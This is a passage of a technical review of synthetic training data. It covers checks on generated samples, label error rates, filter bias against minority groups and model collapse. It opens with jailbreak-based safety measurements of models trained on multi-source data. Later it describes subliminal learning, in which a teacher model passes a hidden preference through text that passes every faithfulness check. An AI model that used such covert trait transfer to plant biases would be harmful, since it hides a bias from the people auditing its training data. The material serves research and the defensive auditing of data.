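Safety results were mixed. The researchers sent the models harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's refusals, and another Llama model rated the replies. These are the shares of seriously harmful replies from the 70B model, which gave 14% before training and 48% after training on human answers:

| Size of source models | One source | Four sources |
|---|---|---|
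| Small | 64% | 40% |
| Medium | 22% | 29% |
| Large | 30% | 51% |

Using more source models helped when the models were small but did harm when they were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models may give conflicting signals about what to refuse, but they did not test this. Models trained on human answers also gave less coherent replies, which could make the replies less useful to an attacker.

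The experiment cannot show that the number of sources caused these differences. The single source was always a Llama model, so the trained model learned from its own answers or those of a closely related model, while three quarters of the multi-source answers came from other model families. A single source from another family might have done as well as four. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of source diversity from that of mixing styles. All the datasets also used the same thousands of human questions, so the experiment did not test whether using several models can make up for a small set of seed questions.

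To check whether a second generator is worth using, a developer can draw one set of 200 samples from the first generator and a mixed set of 100 from each generator, then count the distinct kinds of case in both sets. If the mixed set has no more kinds than the single-generator set, the second generator adds little variety for that task.

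## Checking that each sample still means what was intended

A generated sample can be new, fluent and still wrong for its purpose. Semantic preservation means that a sample keeps the meaning, label or property the developer intended. The requirements depend on the kind of sample.

Each example has to match its label. Suppose a developer asks a model for a negative hotel review, and it writes one that criticizes the lift but recommends the hotel. If the review is still labelled negative, a classifier trained on it learns to associate recommendations with negative reviews.

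A paraphrase has to keep the meaning of the original. A model might turn "Do not drink alcohol while taking this medicine" into "Limit alcohol while taking this medicine", which reads well but no longer forbids alcohol. Changing even a preposition can alter the meaning. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people check 4,452 machine-written paraphrases. In one of them, a job candidate "for a software company" had become a candidate "from a software company".

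A counterfactual is a copy of an example with only one property changed. Developers use counterfactuals to break accidental links, for instance by changing only a patient's sex. If the model also changes the patient's job from engineer to nurse, the copy adds a new link between sex and occupation. *iFlip* (2026) describes a trade-off between changing the label reliably and changing little else, since more reliable label changes usually take more edits.

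### What each check misses

Software can check some samples by running them or applying rules. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A rule for patient records can reject a discharge date earlier than the admission date. These checks cover only what somebody thought to test, and a model often writes the tests too. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), human reviewers judged 53.6% of model-written unit tests to be correct but incomplete, so wrong code could pass them. The tests also rejected good code, since 49% of the samples that failed them passed tests written by junior programmers.

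Chataigner and colleagues filtered paraphrases using grammar rules and scores for similarity and fluency, then compared the results with people's judgements. Of the paraphrases the filter accepted, 92.6% were valid when the task was to make a sentence more formal, but only 42.6% were valid when it was to switch between active and passive voice, so a good result on one kind of change is weak evidence that the filter will work on another.

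A developer can use a classifier that took no part in the generation to predict each sample's label, then discard samples whose predicted label differs from the intended one. *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (2026) used such a classifier to score 1,800 generated examples, and found that adding verification steps to generation kept labels more consistent than prompting alone. But a classifier that does well on ordinary examples may do badly on generated ones, which can be half-changed and ambiguous.

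Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Truth or Twist?* with counterfactuals from five language models. They compared labels from 90 people with those from 15 judge models. On film reviews, the people judged that the label had changed in 42% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompting method. Most judge models put the share higher, often by 20 points or more, so they would have let many failed counterfactuals through. Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 22.78 points across the datasets. Classifiers trained on the original datasets were among the most accurate on ordinary examples but agreed with people least often about counterfactuals. Each human figure rests on only 45 texts, and the people agreed only moderately with one another.

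A two-way entailment check tests whether the original and the paraphrase each imply the other. The medicine example passes in one direction, because someone who drinks no alcohol is also limiting it, but fails in the other, because limiting alcohol still allows a glass of wine. A one-way check could therefore miss the lost prohibition. A two-way check reveals little about tone or reading level, and the models that judge entailment make mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine well-known language models disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 28% to 36% of items from one entailment dataset. People disagreed a lot on a third of those items, so the models' error rate is probably lower on clear-cut paraphrases.

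For instruction data, a developer can show a model only the answer and ask it to reconstruct the instruction. If the original asked for advice for a child with asthma and the reconstruction mentions only asthma, the answer may have ignored that the patient is a child. This check cannot detect factual errors, because a model can still tell from an answer with the wrong dose of a medicine that the question was about the dose.

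Experts can catch all these kinds of error, but they read too slowly to check every sample, and they disagree with one another. An expert checking a counterfactual needs to see the original beside it, because an unwanted change may look natural on its own.

### Error rates in generated data

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, measured label errors in 12,726 product descriptions that a language model had generated for Amazon in four languages. Each description came with a claim about the product, such as "colour: silver", and a label for whether the description supported the claim, contradicted it or left it open. The team had 21 judges (seven models with three prompts each) vote on every label. An expert then decided the 1,416 cases in which the vote contradicted the original label.

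The expert found the original label wrong in 946 of those cases. If every other label was right, 92.6% of the original labels were correct. To test that assumption, an expert checked 400 cases in which the vote had agreed with the label, and overturned 12. After adjusting for how the 400 were chosen, the team estimated that 90.5% of the labels were correct before cleaning and 97.9% after.

The errors were concentrated in the smallest class. These figures come from before the adjustment:

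| Intended label | Samples | Originally correct | Correct after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 5,980 | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Contradicted | 2,240 | 79.3% | 88.7% |
| Left open | 4,506 | 92.8% | 93.6% |

Contradictions made up 18% of the samples but nearly half of the known errors. A developer who generated extra contradictions because real ones were scarce would have got wrong labels on about one in five of them, even though the overall error rate was below 10%.

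Other tasks give very different rates. *FormalRx* (2026) reports that 196 of 200 generated examples of errors in formal mathematics were correctly labelled. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) re-checked two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. It found annotation errors in about 42% of 100 examples from MALLS, which a language model generated, and in 42.5% of 275 examples from FOLIO, which people wrote. The difficulty of the task therefore probably mattered more than whether a person or a model did it. After the corrections, leading models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher, because many of their right answers had counted as wrong under the old labels.

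*MeditronFO* (2026), a project to train medical language models, had a model answer each of 180,725 generated multiple-choice questions eight times. On 7.7% of them, it never chose the answer that the generator had marked as correct. Those questions are worth checking, but 7.7% is not an error rate, because some of them may simply be hard and the two models may make the same mistakes on other questions. The project also had two AI judges screen samples of the data for problems. In one category, one judge flagged 26% of the generated patient cases and the other flagged 8%.

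### When the checker shares the generator's blind spots

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 samples, of which 100 are wrong, and a checker accepts 95% of the 900 correct ones. The quality of the accepted set then depends on how many errors the checker catches:

| | Checker with different blind spots | Checker with the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong samples accepted | 20 | 70 |
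| Correct samples accepted | 855 | 855 |
| Share of accepted samples that are wrong | 2.3% | 7.6% |

Both checkers reject fairly few samples, 125 and 75. The worse checker makes the generator look better because it rejects fewer, so a developer with no known errors to test the checkers on could easily prefer the worse one.

The Amazon panel's results were close to those in the first column. The team estimated that about 9.5% of the original labels were wrong, that the vote flagged 78% of those, and that 2.4% of the labels it accepted were still wrong. The vote also flagged 470 correct labels, so discarding every flagged sample would have removed correctly labeled data. Such losses may affect some groups more than others (see "Filtering samples without removing minorities").

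Adding a second checker helps less if both make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If two checkers accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the wrong samples, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors will both miss 4% of them if their misses are independent, but 9.8% if their misses have a correlation of 0.36.

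The evidence is mixed for the common advice to use a checker from another model family. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, and read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet both models accepted 8.9% of false claims in different-family pairs, only slightly less than the 9.8% in same-family pairs. With a second way of reading the verdicts, the share was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The accuracy of each checker mattered at least as much as its family. In the Amazon study, three models from different families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

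Large panels have the same problem. Kohli estimates how many independent votes k judges are worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. For the nine entailment judges φ was 0.391, which makes them worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The 21 Amazon judges were worth about 2.6 votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts another panel of ten at 3.5.

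Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

Checking for contradictions can reveal some errors that models share, without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. The method misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. A developer can also plant samples with known errors and count how many the checker catches, although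 planted errors may be easier to spot than the generator's own. AI judges that compare answers by quality have further biases (see "Expanding a small set of human preference judgements").

### How many samples to audit

If an expert reads 300 randomly chosen samples and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 1%. The calculation is the same as for a group missing from a small seed. At an error rate of 0.99%, all 300 samples would be correct only 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of samples read approximates this upper limit. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

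The limit applies only to the population that the 300 samples came from. If 10% of the generated patients are rural, a random audit of 300 includes about 30 rural records. Even if those 30 contain no errors, the error rate in rural records could still be nearly 10%. Setting a 1% limit for rural patients requires auditing 300 rural records. In the FormalRx audit, the 200 examples covered 28 categories of error, or about seven each. A category with seven correct examples out of seven could still have an error rate of 35%.

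The calculation also assumes that the expert notices every error. If the expert misses a third of them, finding no errors in 300 samples supports an upper limit of only about 1.5% on the error rate. It therefore makes sense to audit rare groups and difficult labels separately, and to draw the audit samples after filtering, because the final model will learn from the samples that remain.

### Traits that pass through faithful text

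A sample can pass every check of its meaning and still change the model that learns from it. In 2025, Cloud and others reported that a language model prompted to favour owls (the teacher) could write lists of numbers that made another copy of the model (the student) favour owls too after training on them. They called this subliminal learning.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether the same thing happens with ordinary sentences. They collected 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals and had two teachers, both GPT-4.1 nano (a small OpenAI model), paraphrase each one several times. One teacher was instructed to love dolphins, and the other, neutral teacher had no instructions. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, from 0 to 1, and the team discarded those that scored 0.95 or less and any that contained words related to dolphins. A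 third model rejected only about 2% of a sample of the rest. The team then trained two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, each on 10,000 paraphrases from a different teacher, and asked both copies 50 questions about their favourite animal.

The student of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the neutral teacher's student. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the effect was still 18.1 points. The original sentences expressed no liking for dolphins, so the teacher introduced this bias.

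No person checked the paraphrases systematically, and both checking models came from OpenAI, so they may miss the same errors. But a few softened insults could hardly explain the effect, because it was about as strong with neutral sentences. Two larger limitations are that the experiment used one model as both teacher and student, and that only two of the five animals had strong effects.

### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

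In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from training with LoRA. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, whose rank limits how many independent directions the training can move the model in. Using number lists and open models, they found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. A model trained under its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt, and in 12.9% without a system prompt. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so LoRA could in principle explain the paraphrase result.

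*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the pattern across ranks came from using the same learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, for every rank, although low ranks need a larger one. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 lists, but repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not have the same effect.

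Feng and colleagues reported each student's results at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so their figures show how strong the effect can be rather than its usual strength. Their results still refute the claim that the effect needs LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo also found transfer with full training in a much smaller model (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

They also found that a teacher can pass its preference to a different model, but the effect is much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student of an unbiased teacher, with a median increase of 35.3 points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, and the median increase among them was 0.8 points. Using a generator from a different family than the model being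 trained should therefore reduce the risk, though it may not remove it.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a fixed shift in its internal activity that imitates the teacher's instructions. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found such a shift only when they had biased the teacher by adding one directly, not when they had used instructions. When they added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Noise should weaken a signal that depends on meaningful associations, so the increase suggests that much of the signal has no meaning a reader could find.

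Statistical tests may detect some of it. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of models but only 5% to 36% in another, so comparing frequencies would not be a dependable test.

Developers can test for this more directly by copying the design of the paraphrase experiment. They train one trial model on the generated data and another on the same material from a neutral generator, then ask both about subjects the data never mention. Feng and colleagues advise auditors to consider how the data will be used, because the same samples can be nearly harmless under one training method and transfer a strong bias under another. The trial should therefore use the planned training method and, if possible, the planned amount of data. This test can reveal only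 the traits developers think to ask about.

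## Filtering samples without removing minorities

A filter that makes few mistakes overall can still change the make-up of a dataset if it rejects valid samples from some groups more often than from others. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 valid patient records, 1,000 of them rural. A quality filter accepts 60% of the rural records and 90% of the rest, perhaps because its developers tuned it on city patients. The filter keeps 600 rural records and 8,100 others, so the rural share falls from 10% to 6.9%. The overall acceptance rate of 87% looks good, but 31% of the rejected records are rural.

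If the developer trains a new generator on the accepted records and filters its output in the same way, the share falls to 4.7%. Each pass multiplies the odds of drawing a rural record by the ratio of the acceptance rates:

new odds = old odds × (rural acceptance rate / other acceptance rate)

Here the ratio is 2/3, and after five passes the rural share is 1.4%. Rerunning a fixed filter on the records it accepted would remove nothing more, because it would accept them all again. The rural share falls further only with new samples or another filter with a similar bias. If the region is 20% rural, as in the earlier example, the generator only reproduced the seed's shortfall, and the filter increased it.

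### Unequal acceptance in real text

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 automatic filters and found that most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language, a variety of English used by many Black Americans. C4, a collection of web text, exists in versions with and without filtering by a list of banned words. This filter kept about 92% of all documents but only 63% of those that a classifier had identified as African American Language, which is close to the rates in the rural example.

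However, the classifier was unreliable. Human annotators found features of African American Language in fewer than half of the documents they checked, and many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names. Some of the removed documents may also have deserved removal. The block list also changed the mix of features within the group. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and far less common afterwards.

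Filters for synthetic data can also remove minority samples. *MedEqualizer* (2025) describes a method that generates extra medical records for rare combinations of gender, race and age, then filters them with a model that learns a boundary around most real records. Such a boundary may exclude the unusual but valid patients that the augmentation is meant to represent.

### Repeated selection and its endpoint

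Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where repeated selection leads. In their model, a generator produces K candidates and a selector picks one, with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the reward the selector gives candidate x. The next generator trains on the picks. With a very large K, the probability of x after t rounds is

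p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) × e^(t × r(x))

This is the formula for preference training in "Getting varied rather than repetitive samples", with the penalty strength β set to 1/t, so each extra round has the same effect as weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model. In the rural example, the difference in reward is only log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, but every round adds it again.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is a sample's reward, keeps rising as long as samples differ in reward. In the limit, only the samples with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions. A selector that scores all valid samples equally would therefore preserve the proportions of the groups, while any lasting difference in score between groups would eventually remove the lower-scoring one. The proof assumes that each generator learns the selected data perfectly.

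They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier recognised with high confidence, whatever the class. The class shares became increasingly uneven over ten rounds because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. The original photographs were balanced, so the filter introduced this bias.

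When two thirds of each round's training data were real, the class shares stayed roughly equal. In the rural example, the same mixture would keep the rural share at about 8.6% instead of letting it fall towards zero. However, if the selector chooses among four candidates, the paper's guarantee that the output stays close to the real data applies only when less than a quarter of the training data are synthetic.

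Real data may also protect a model less when the selector is hostile or its preferences change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from people who deliberately selected bad samples. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses preferences that shift in response to the model's output, which changes the endpoint of the training loop, and proposes a way to choose the real data and their weight in the mixture.

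### Selecting with a narrow reference

Developers often judge synthetic samples by how closely they resemble real ones. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that this practice can cause collapse when the real reference covers only part of the population. In their mathematical model, the data follow a bell curve and the filter keeps the samples nearest a fixed target. The average moves to the target and the variance shrinks towards zero, quickly at first and then slowly. This happens even if the developer keeps the data from every earlier round, a measure that prevents collapse when there is no selection.

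They then retrained diffusion models for ten rounds, generating four times as many images as they needed and keeping a quarter. The reference images belonged to ten separate parties, such as hospitals that cannot share records, and each party's set was skewed. The table gives an image distance from real data, where lower is better, and coverage of the real data, where higher is better:

| Selection method | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: coverage | Faces: distance | Faces: coverage |
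|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 | 96 | 0.28 |
| Nearest to the reference average | 116 | 0.35 | 87 | 0.46 |
| Matching the reference's covariance | 115 | 0.47 | 92 | 0.51 |
| Pooled reference | 71 | 0.58 | 69 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, choosing images near the reference average was worse than choosing at random. On faces it was better, probably because faces are so similar that even a skewed reference is a reasonable guide. Selection reduced the damage on CIFAR-10 when each party's reference was representative. The harm from selection therefore depends on how much the reference leaves out.

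The pooled reference combines information from all ten parties without sharing their raw images. It gave the best results, but Qiao and colleagues warn that it could enforce a bias that most of the parties share. Their first generator learned from a large training set, so the experiment tests the effect of narrow references more directly than the effect of small seeds.

### When verification prevents collapse

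Selection can also protect a model. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derived a condition for questions with two possible answers. Let p be the share of generated answers that are wrong, φ the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and ψ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With unlimited synthetic data, training succeeds if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

This condition holds exactly when more of the accepted answers are correct than wrong. Without a verifier, p, the share of generated answers that are wrong, must be below 50%. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises that limit to 75%.

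The condition can hold overall and fail for a small group. Suppose 70% of the answers about rural patients are wrong, and the verifier accepts 60% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 of these answers, it accepts 18 correct and 21 wrong. The condition also covers only accuracy, so a verifier could meet it in every group and still shrink the rural share. The result therefore does not contradict the theory of repeated selection.

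Feng and colleagues trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, a standard property of matrices, and it was right 20.2% of the time. They then trained new models on its answers. Training on ten million unfiltered answers produced a worse model than the original, while filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model outperformed the original even when the verifier accepted about 54% of the wrong answers along with all the correct ones. At an error rate of 80%, the formula gives a limit of only about 25%, so it is a rough guide here.

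A second experiment used news summaries written by the language model Llama-2. Selecting the summaries closest to human-written ones worked best. Llama-2's own selections also improved the results, but Llama-3's were about as useful as random ones, even though Llama-3 was the better summariser. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn. Selecting easy examples can raise an average score while leaving out difficult or unusual cases.

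In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that, for linear regression, many rounds of filtering with an imperfect verifier move the model's estimate to the centre of the range the verifier treats as plausible, provided the number of accepted samples keeps growing. Suppose the true value is 10, the seed estimate is 14, and the verifier's centre is 11. Filtering then cuts the error from 4 to 1. If the seed estimate were 10.5, the same filtering would double the error from 0.5 to 1. A verifier therefore helps in the long run only if its bias is smaller than the seed estimate's error.

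An image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits was retrained for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. The best version reached an image distance of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. Without a verifier to filter them, the images got much worse. But the successful verifier had been trained on 60,000 real digits, 120 times as many as the seed. With weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real images, the gains stopped early or reversed.

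*Spend Wisely* (2025) found that models trained on filtered answers to maths problems improved at first and then got worse when the number of samples per round stayed constant. Increasing the number each round usually gave steadier progress.

### When selection removes variables

Filtering can remove variables from a dataset as well as samples. When a dataset has thousands of variables, analysts often keep only those most strongly associated with the outcome, a step called screening. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites the work by Qiao and colleagues as evidence that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse, and examines the selection of variables instead. In its setting, each new model learns from outcomes supplied by the previous model.

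In the simplest case, the variables are uncorrelated and each model learns from r examples of p variables, with r smaller than p. On average it recovers a fraction r/p of the signal, so after g generations the remaining fraction is

(r/p)^g

With 500 examples and 1,000 variables, about 3% of the signal is left after five generations. The sampling noise in the ranking does not shrink with it, so the relevant variables become hard to tell from the others. If the labels contain no added noise, screening eventually becomes random. If three of the 1,000 variables matter and an analyst keeps 50, the chance of keeping all three is then about 1 in 8,500. Screening can fail sooner when variables are correlated, because an irrelevant variable may outrank a relevant one even in an unlimited sample.

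A later model cannot use a variable that screening has discarded, so better fitting cannot repair the loss unless the remaining variables carry the same information. Zhang and Chen tested this on a table with 71 observations and 4,088 genes, using three screening methods and 100 random splits of the data. Repeated labelling changed which genes all three methods selected. Predictions got worse even when the final model trained on real labels, so the harm came from screening.

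Using real labels for half the observations generally helped. Keeping the data from all earlier generations preserved the original selection best for two of the three methods, but was less stable for the third. An analyst who still has the real labels can also choose the variables using only those labels. Zhang and Chen did not study minority groups, but a variable that matters only for a small group would often be weakly associated with the outcome overall, and so would be among the easiest to lose.

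### Protecting groups during filtering

A developer can start by logging how many samples from each group the generator produces and how many the filter accepts. This requires group labels and enough samples. With 60 rural candidates, an acceptance rate of 60% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A low rate may mean that the filter wrongly rejects rural patients or that the generator makes more mistakes about them. To tell which, the developer can run the filter on real records from each group that it was not trained on. If it rejects many real rural patients, the problem is in the filter.

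Setting a separate threshold for each group can make the filter accept valid samples at the same rate across groups, but it may let in more errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 generated rural samples are wrong, and the filter accepts 60% of the valid samples and 20% of the wrong ones. About 8% of the accepted samples are then wrong. If a looser threshold accepts 90% of the valid samples and 60% of the wrong ones, that share rises to about 14%.

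A quota keeps the strict threshold and generates more candidates until each group has enough accepted samples. In the first example, the developer needs 900 rural records to restore the 10% share, which takes 1,500 candidates at an acceptance rate of 60%. The number of candidates needed rises steeply when few are accepted. This happens with hard maths problems when developers train models on the models' own correct solutions, and without extra attempts these problems drop out of the data. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of allowing 2, 10 and 100 attempts at increasingly hard problems. *DART-Math* (2024) also set quotas by difficulty, but could not fill some of them even after extensive sampling. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) reduces the number of failed attempts by giving the model parts of a known solution, which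 is possible only when a solution is available.

Quotas also don't correct the filter's bias within each group. Yi and colleagues kept the top 10% of images for each digit because easy digits would otherwise have dominated, but their verifier still rejected the harder-to-generate forms of a digit more often. Setting quotas for narrower groups would correct some of this bias, but each group would contain fewer real examples for checking the filter.

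Someone has to read rejected samples to find valid cases that the groups and quotas miss. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited the filters that developers apply to pretraining text and found that they disproportionately removed mentions of marginalised groups. Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged content. The filters relied heavily on banned words, yet often missed private information and explicit hate speech. A developer can ask an expert to read a random batch of rejected samples from each group, including some that scored far below the threshold. This takes time that the expert could spend checking accepted samples.

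## Testing the expanded dataset as a whole

A dataset can pass every check on its individual samples and still misrepresent the population. To find such problems, a developer has to compare the whole expanded set with real data and test the models trained on the expanded set.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Researchers usually compare images or texts through their embeddings. They draw a ball around each real example, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour, and treat these balls as the region where real data occur. Balls around the synthetic samples mark out the synthetic region in the same way. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, give the formulas for four common scores:

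- Precision = synthetic samples inside at least one real ball / all synthetic samples
- Recall = real examples inside at least one synthetic ball / all real examples
- Density = average number of real balls that contain a synthetic sample / k
- Coverage = real balls that contain at least one synthetic sample / all real balls

Precision and density measure fidelity, or how realistic the samples are. Recall and coverage measure diversity.

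Suppose age is the only attribute, k is 1, and the real patients are 30, 32, 35, 70 and 90 years old. The 30-year-old's nearest neighbour is two years away, so the 30-year-old's ball runs from 28 to 32. The two oldest patients are 20 years apart, so their balls run from 50 to 90 and from 70 to 110. A generator produces patients aged 31, 33, 36, 52 and 105. Precision, recall and coverage are all 100%, and density is 1.4, above its usual ideal of 1, even though the generator has replaced patients of 70 and 90 with patients of 52 and 105. The balls are largest where real examples are sparse, so these scores allow the largest errors in rare cases.

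### Why high scores can mislead

The same thing happens with photographs. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, added increasing noise to 5,000 images. Precision stayed at 1.00 and coverage never fell below 0.99, even when the damage was easy to see. They propose directly measuring the distance from each synthetic sample to the nearest real example, and from each real example to the nearest synthetic one. In the age example, the three younger patients are each 1 year from the nearest synthetic patient, while the two older ones are 16.5 years away on average. An average over a large dataset could still hide large distances in a small group, so it makes sense to calculate the distance for each group separately.

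Density has a different weakness. It is an average, so high scores in crowded regions can offset bad samples. In an example by Salvy and colleagues, two synthetic samples score 1.5 each and a third, far from any real data, scores 0, which gives a perfect average of 1. Capping each sample's score at 1 lowers the average to 2/3 and reveals the bad sample.

Coverage can be too high because one synthetic sample may count for several real examples. If the generated ages were 31, 33, 34, 36 and 80, coverage would be 100%, because 80 lies within the balls around both older patients. *CADMA* (2026) pairs each synthetic sample with at most one real example, which lowers the score here to 80%. In controlled tests, this method's average error was 0.027, compared with 0.209 for ordinary coverage. However, its default setting uses 70 neighbours, more than a seed of fifty examples can supply.

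Many image studies report a single score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of the two sets of embeddings. Lower is better. Vashist and colleagues calculated it for 10,000 real photographs, less than 1% of the collection they came from, and got 4.13, which would normally suggest a very strong generator. A generator that only reproduced those photographs from memory would get the same score.

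Synthetic data can improve greatly on an overall distance measure and still have low coverage. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* compared shopper personas written by language models with the preferences of about 268,000 Amazon reviewers. Basing the personas on real users' histories reduced one distance measure about thirtyfold, but coverage was still only 4.6% to 9.4%.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six fidelity metrics and six diversity metrics on artificial data for which they knew how a good metric should behave. Every metric failed many of the tests. None could reliably detect a large difference in one dimension among many identical ones, so a table with one badly wrong column could still score well. Dataset size affected all of the metrics, and it still affected many of them at around 10,000 examples. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric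 can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, although an imperfect one may help to compare generators. Salvy and colleagues designed their capped scores to have a meaningful scale, but their main tests used 25,000 real images.

A second batch of real examples gives a developer something to compare the scores with. For coverage, the expected score of a perfect generator can also be calculated. A real ball stays empty only if the k nearest neighbours of its centre, drawn from both sets together, all happen to be real. With equally large sets, the expected coverage is therefore about

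1 − 1/2^k

This is 50% when k is 1 and 97% when k is 5, so the same score can be excellent at one setting and poor at another.

### Telling real from synthetic

Another test trains a classifier to distinguish real examples from synthetic ones. If half the test examples are real, the best possible accuracy is

1/2 + 1/4 × Σ |p(x) − g(x)|

where p(x) and g(x) are the shares of each kind of case x in the real and synthetic data. An accuracy of 50% means that the two sets are indistinguishable.

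This test is weak at finding missing groups. If 10% of real patients are rural and the generator produces none, the highest possible accuracy is 55%. With 100 test examples from each set, the standard error is 3.5 points, so that result could easily be due to chance. For a group that makes up 2% of patients, the highest possible accuracy is 51%.

The classifier can also reach nearly 100% accuracy because of a harmless difference. For example, weights might be in whole kilograms in the real records but include decimals in the synthetic ones. A developer should find out which attributes the classifier relies on, fix any trivial differences and run the test again. An accuracy near 50% may mean only that the classifier is poor or had too few real examples to learn from.

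### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

The most direct test of training data is to train a model on them and measure its performance on held-out real data. Two comparisons are useful:

gain from adding = score(real + synthetic) − score(real)

loss from replacing = score(real) − score(synthetic)

In the pose experiment described at the start, the best mixed set gained 0.015 and the unfiltered synthetic set alone lost 0.297.

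In October 2026, the journal JMIR AI published a systematic review of 160 medical-imaging studies by Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*. Adding synthetic images to real ones was associated with these median improvements:

| Measure | Median change |
|---|---|
| Precision of classification | +7.8% |
| Recall of classification | +5.3% |
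| Accuracy | +4.3% |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | +4.0% |
| Overlap with the correct outline (Dice) | +1.2% |

Here, precision is the share of positive diagnoses that were right, and recall is the share of real cases the program found. Dice scores apply to programs that outline organs or tumours. The median Dice score fell by 10.2% when synthetic images replaced the real ones.

The review supports using synthetic images as a supplement, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) had a low overall risk of bias. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues did not combine the results into a single estimate because the studies differed too much and reported their statistics too incompletely. If researchers publish successful experiments more often than failures, the medians are too high. About three quarters of the studies used GANs, so the results may not apply to newer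 generators. The medians also do not show whether rare groups benefited.

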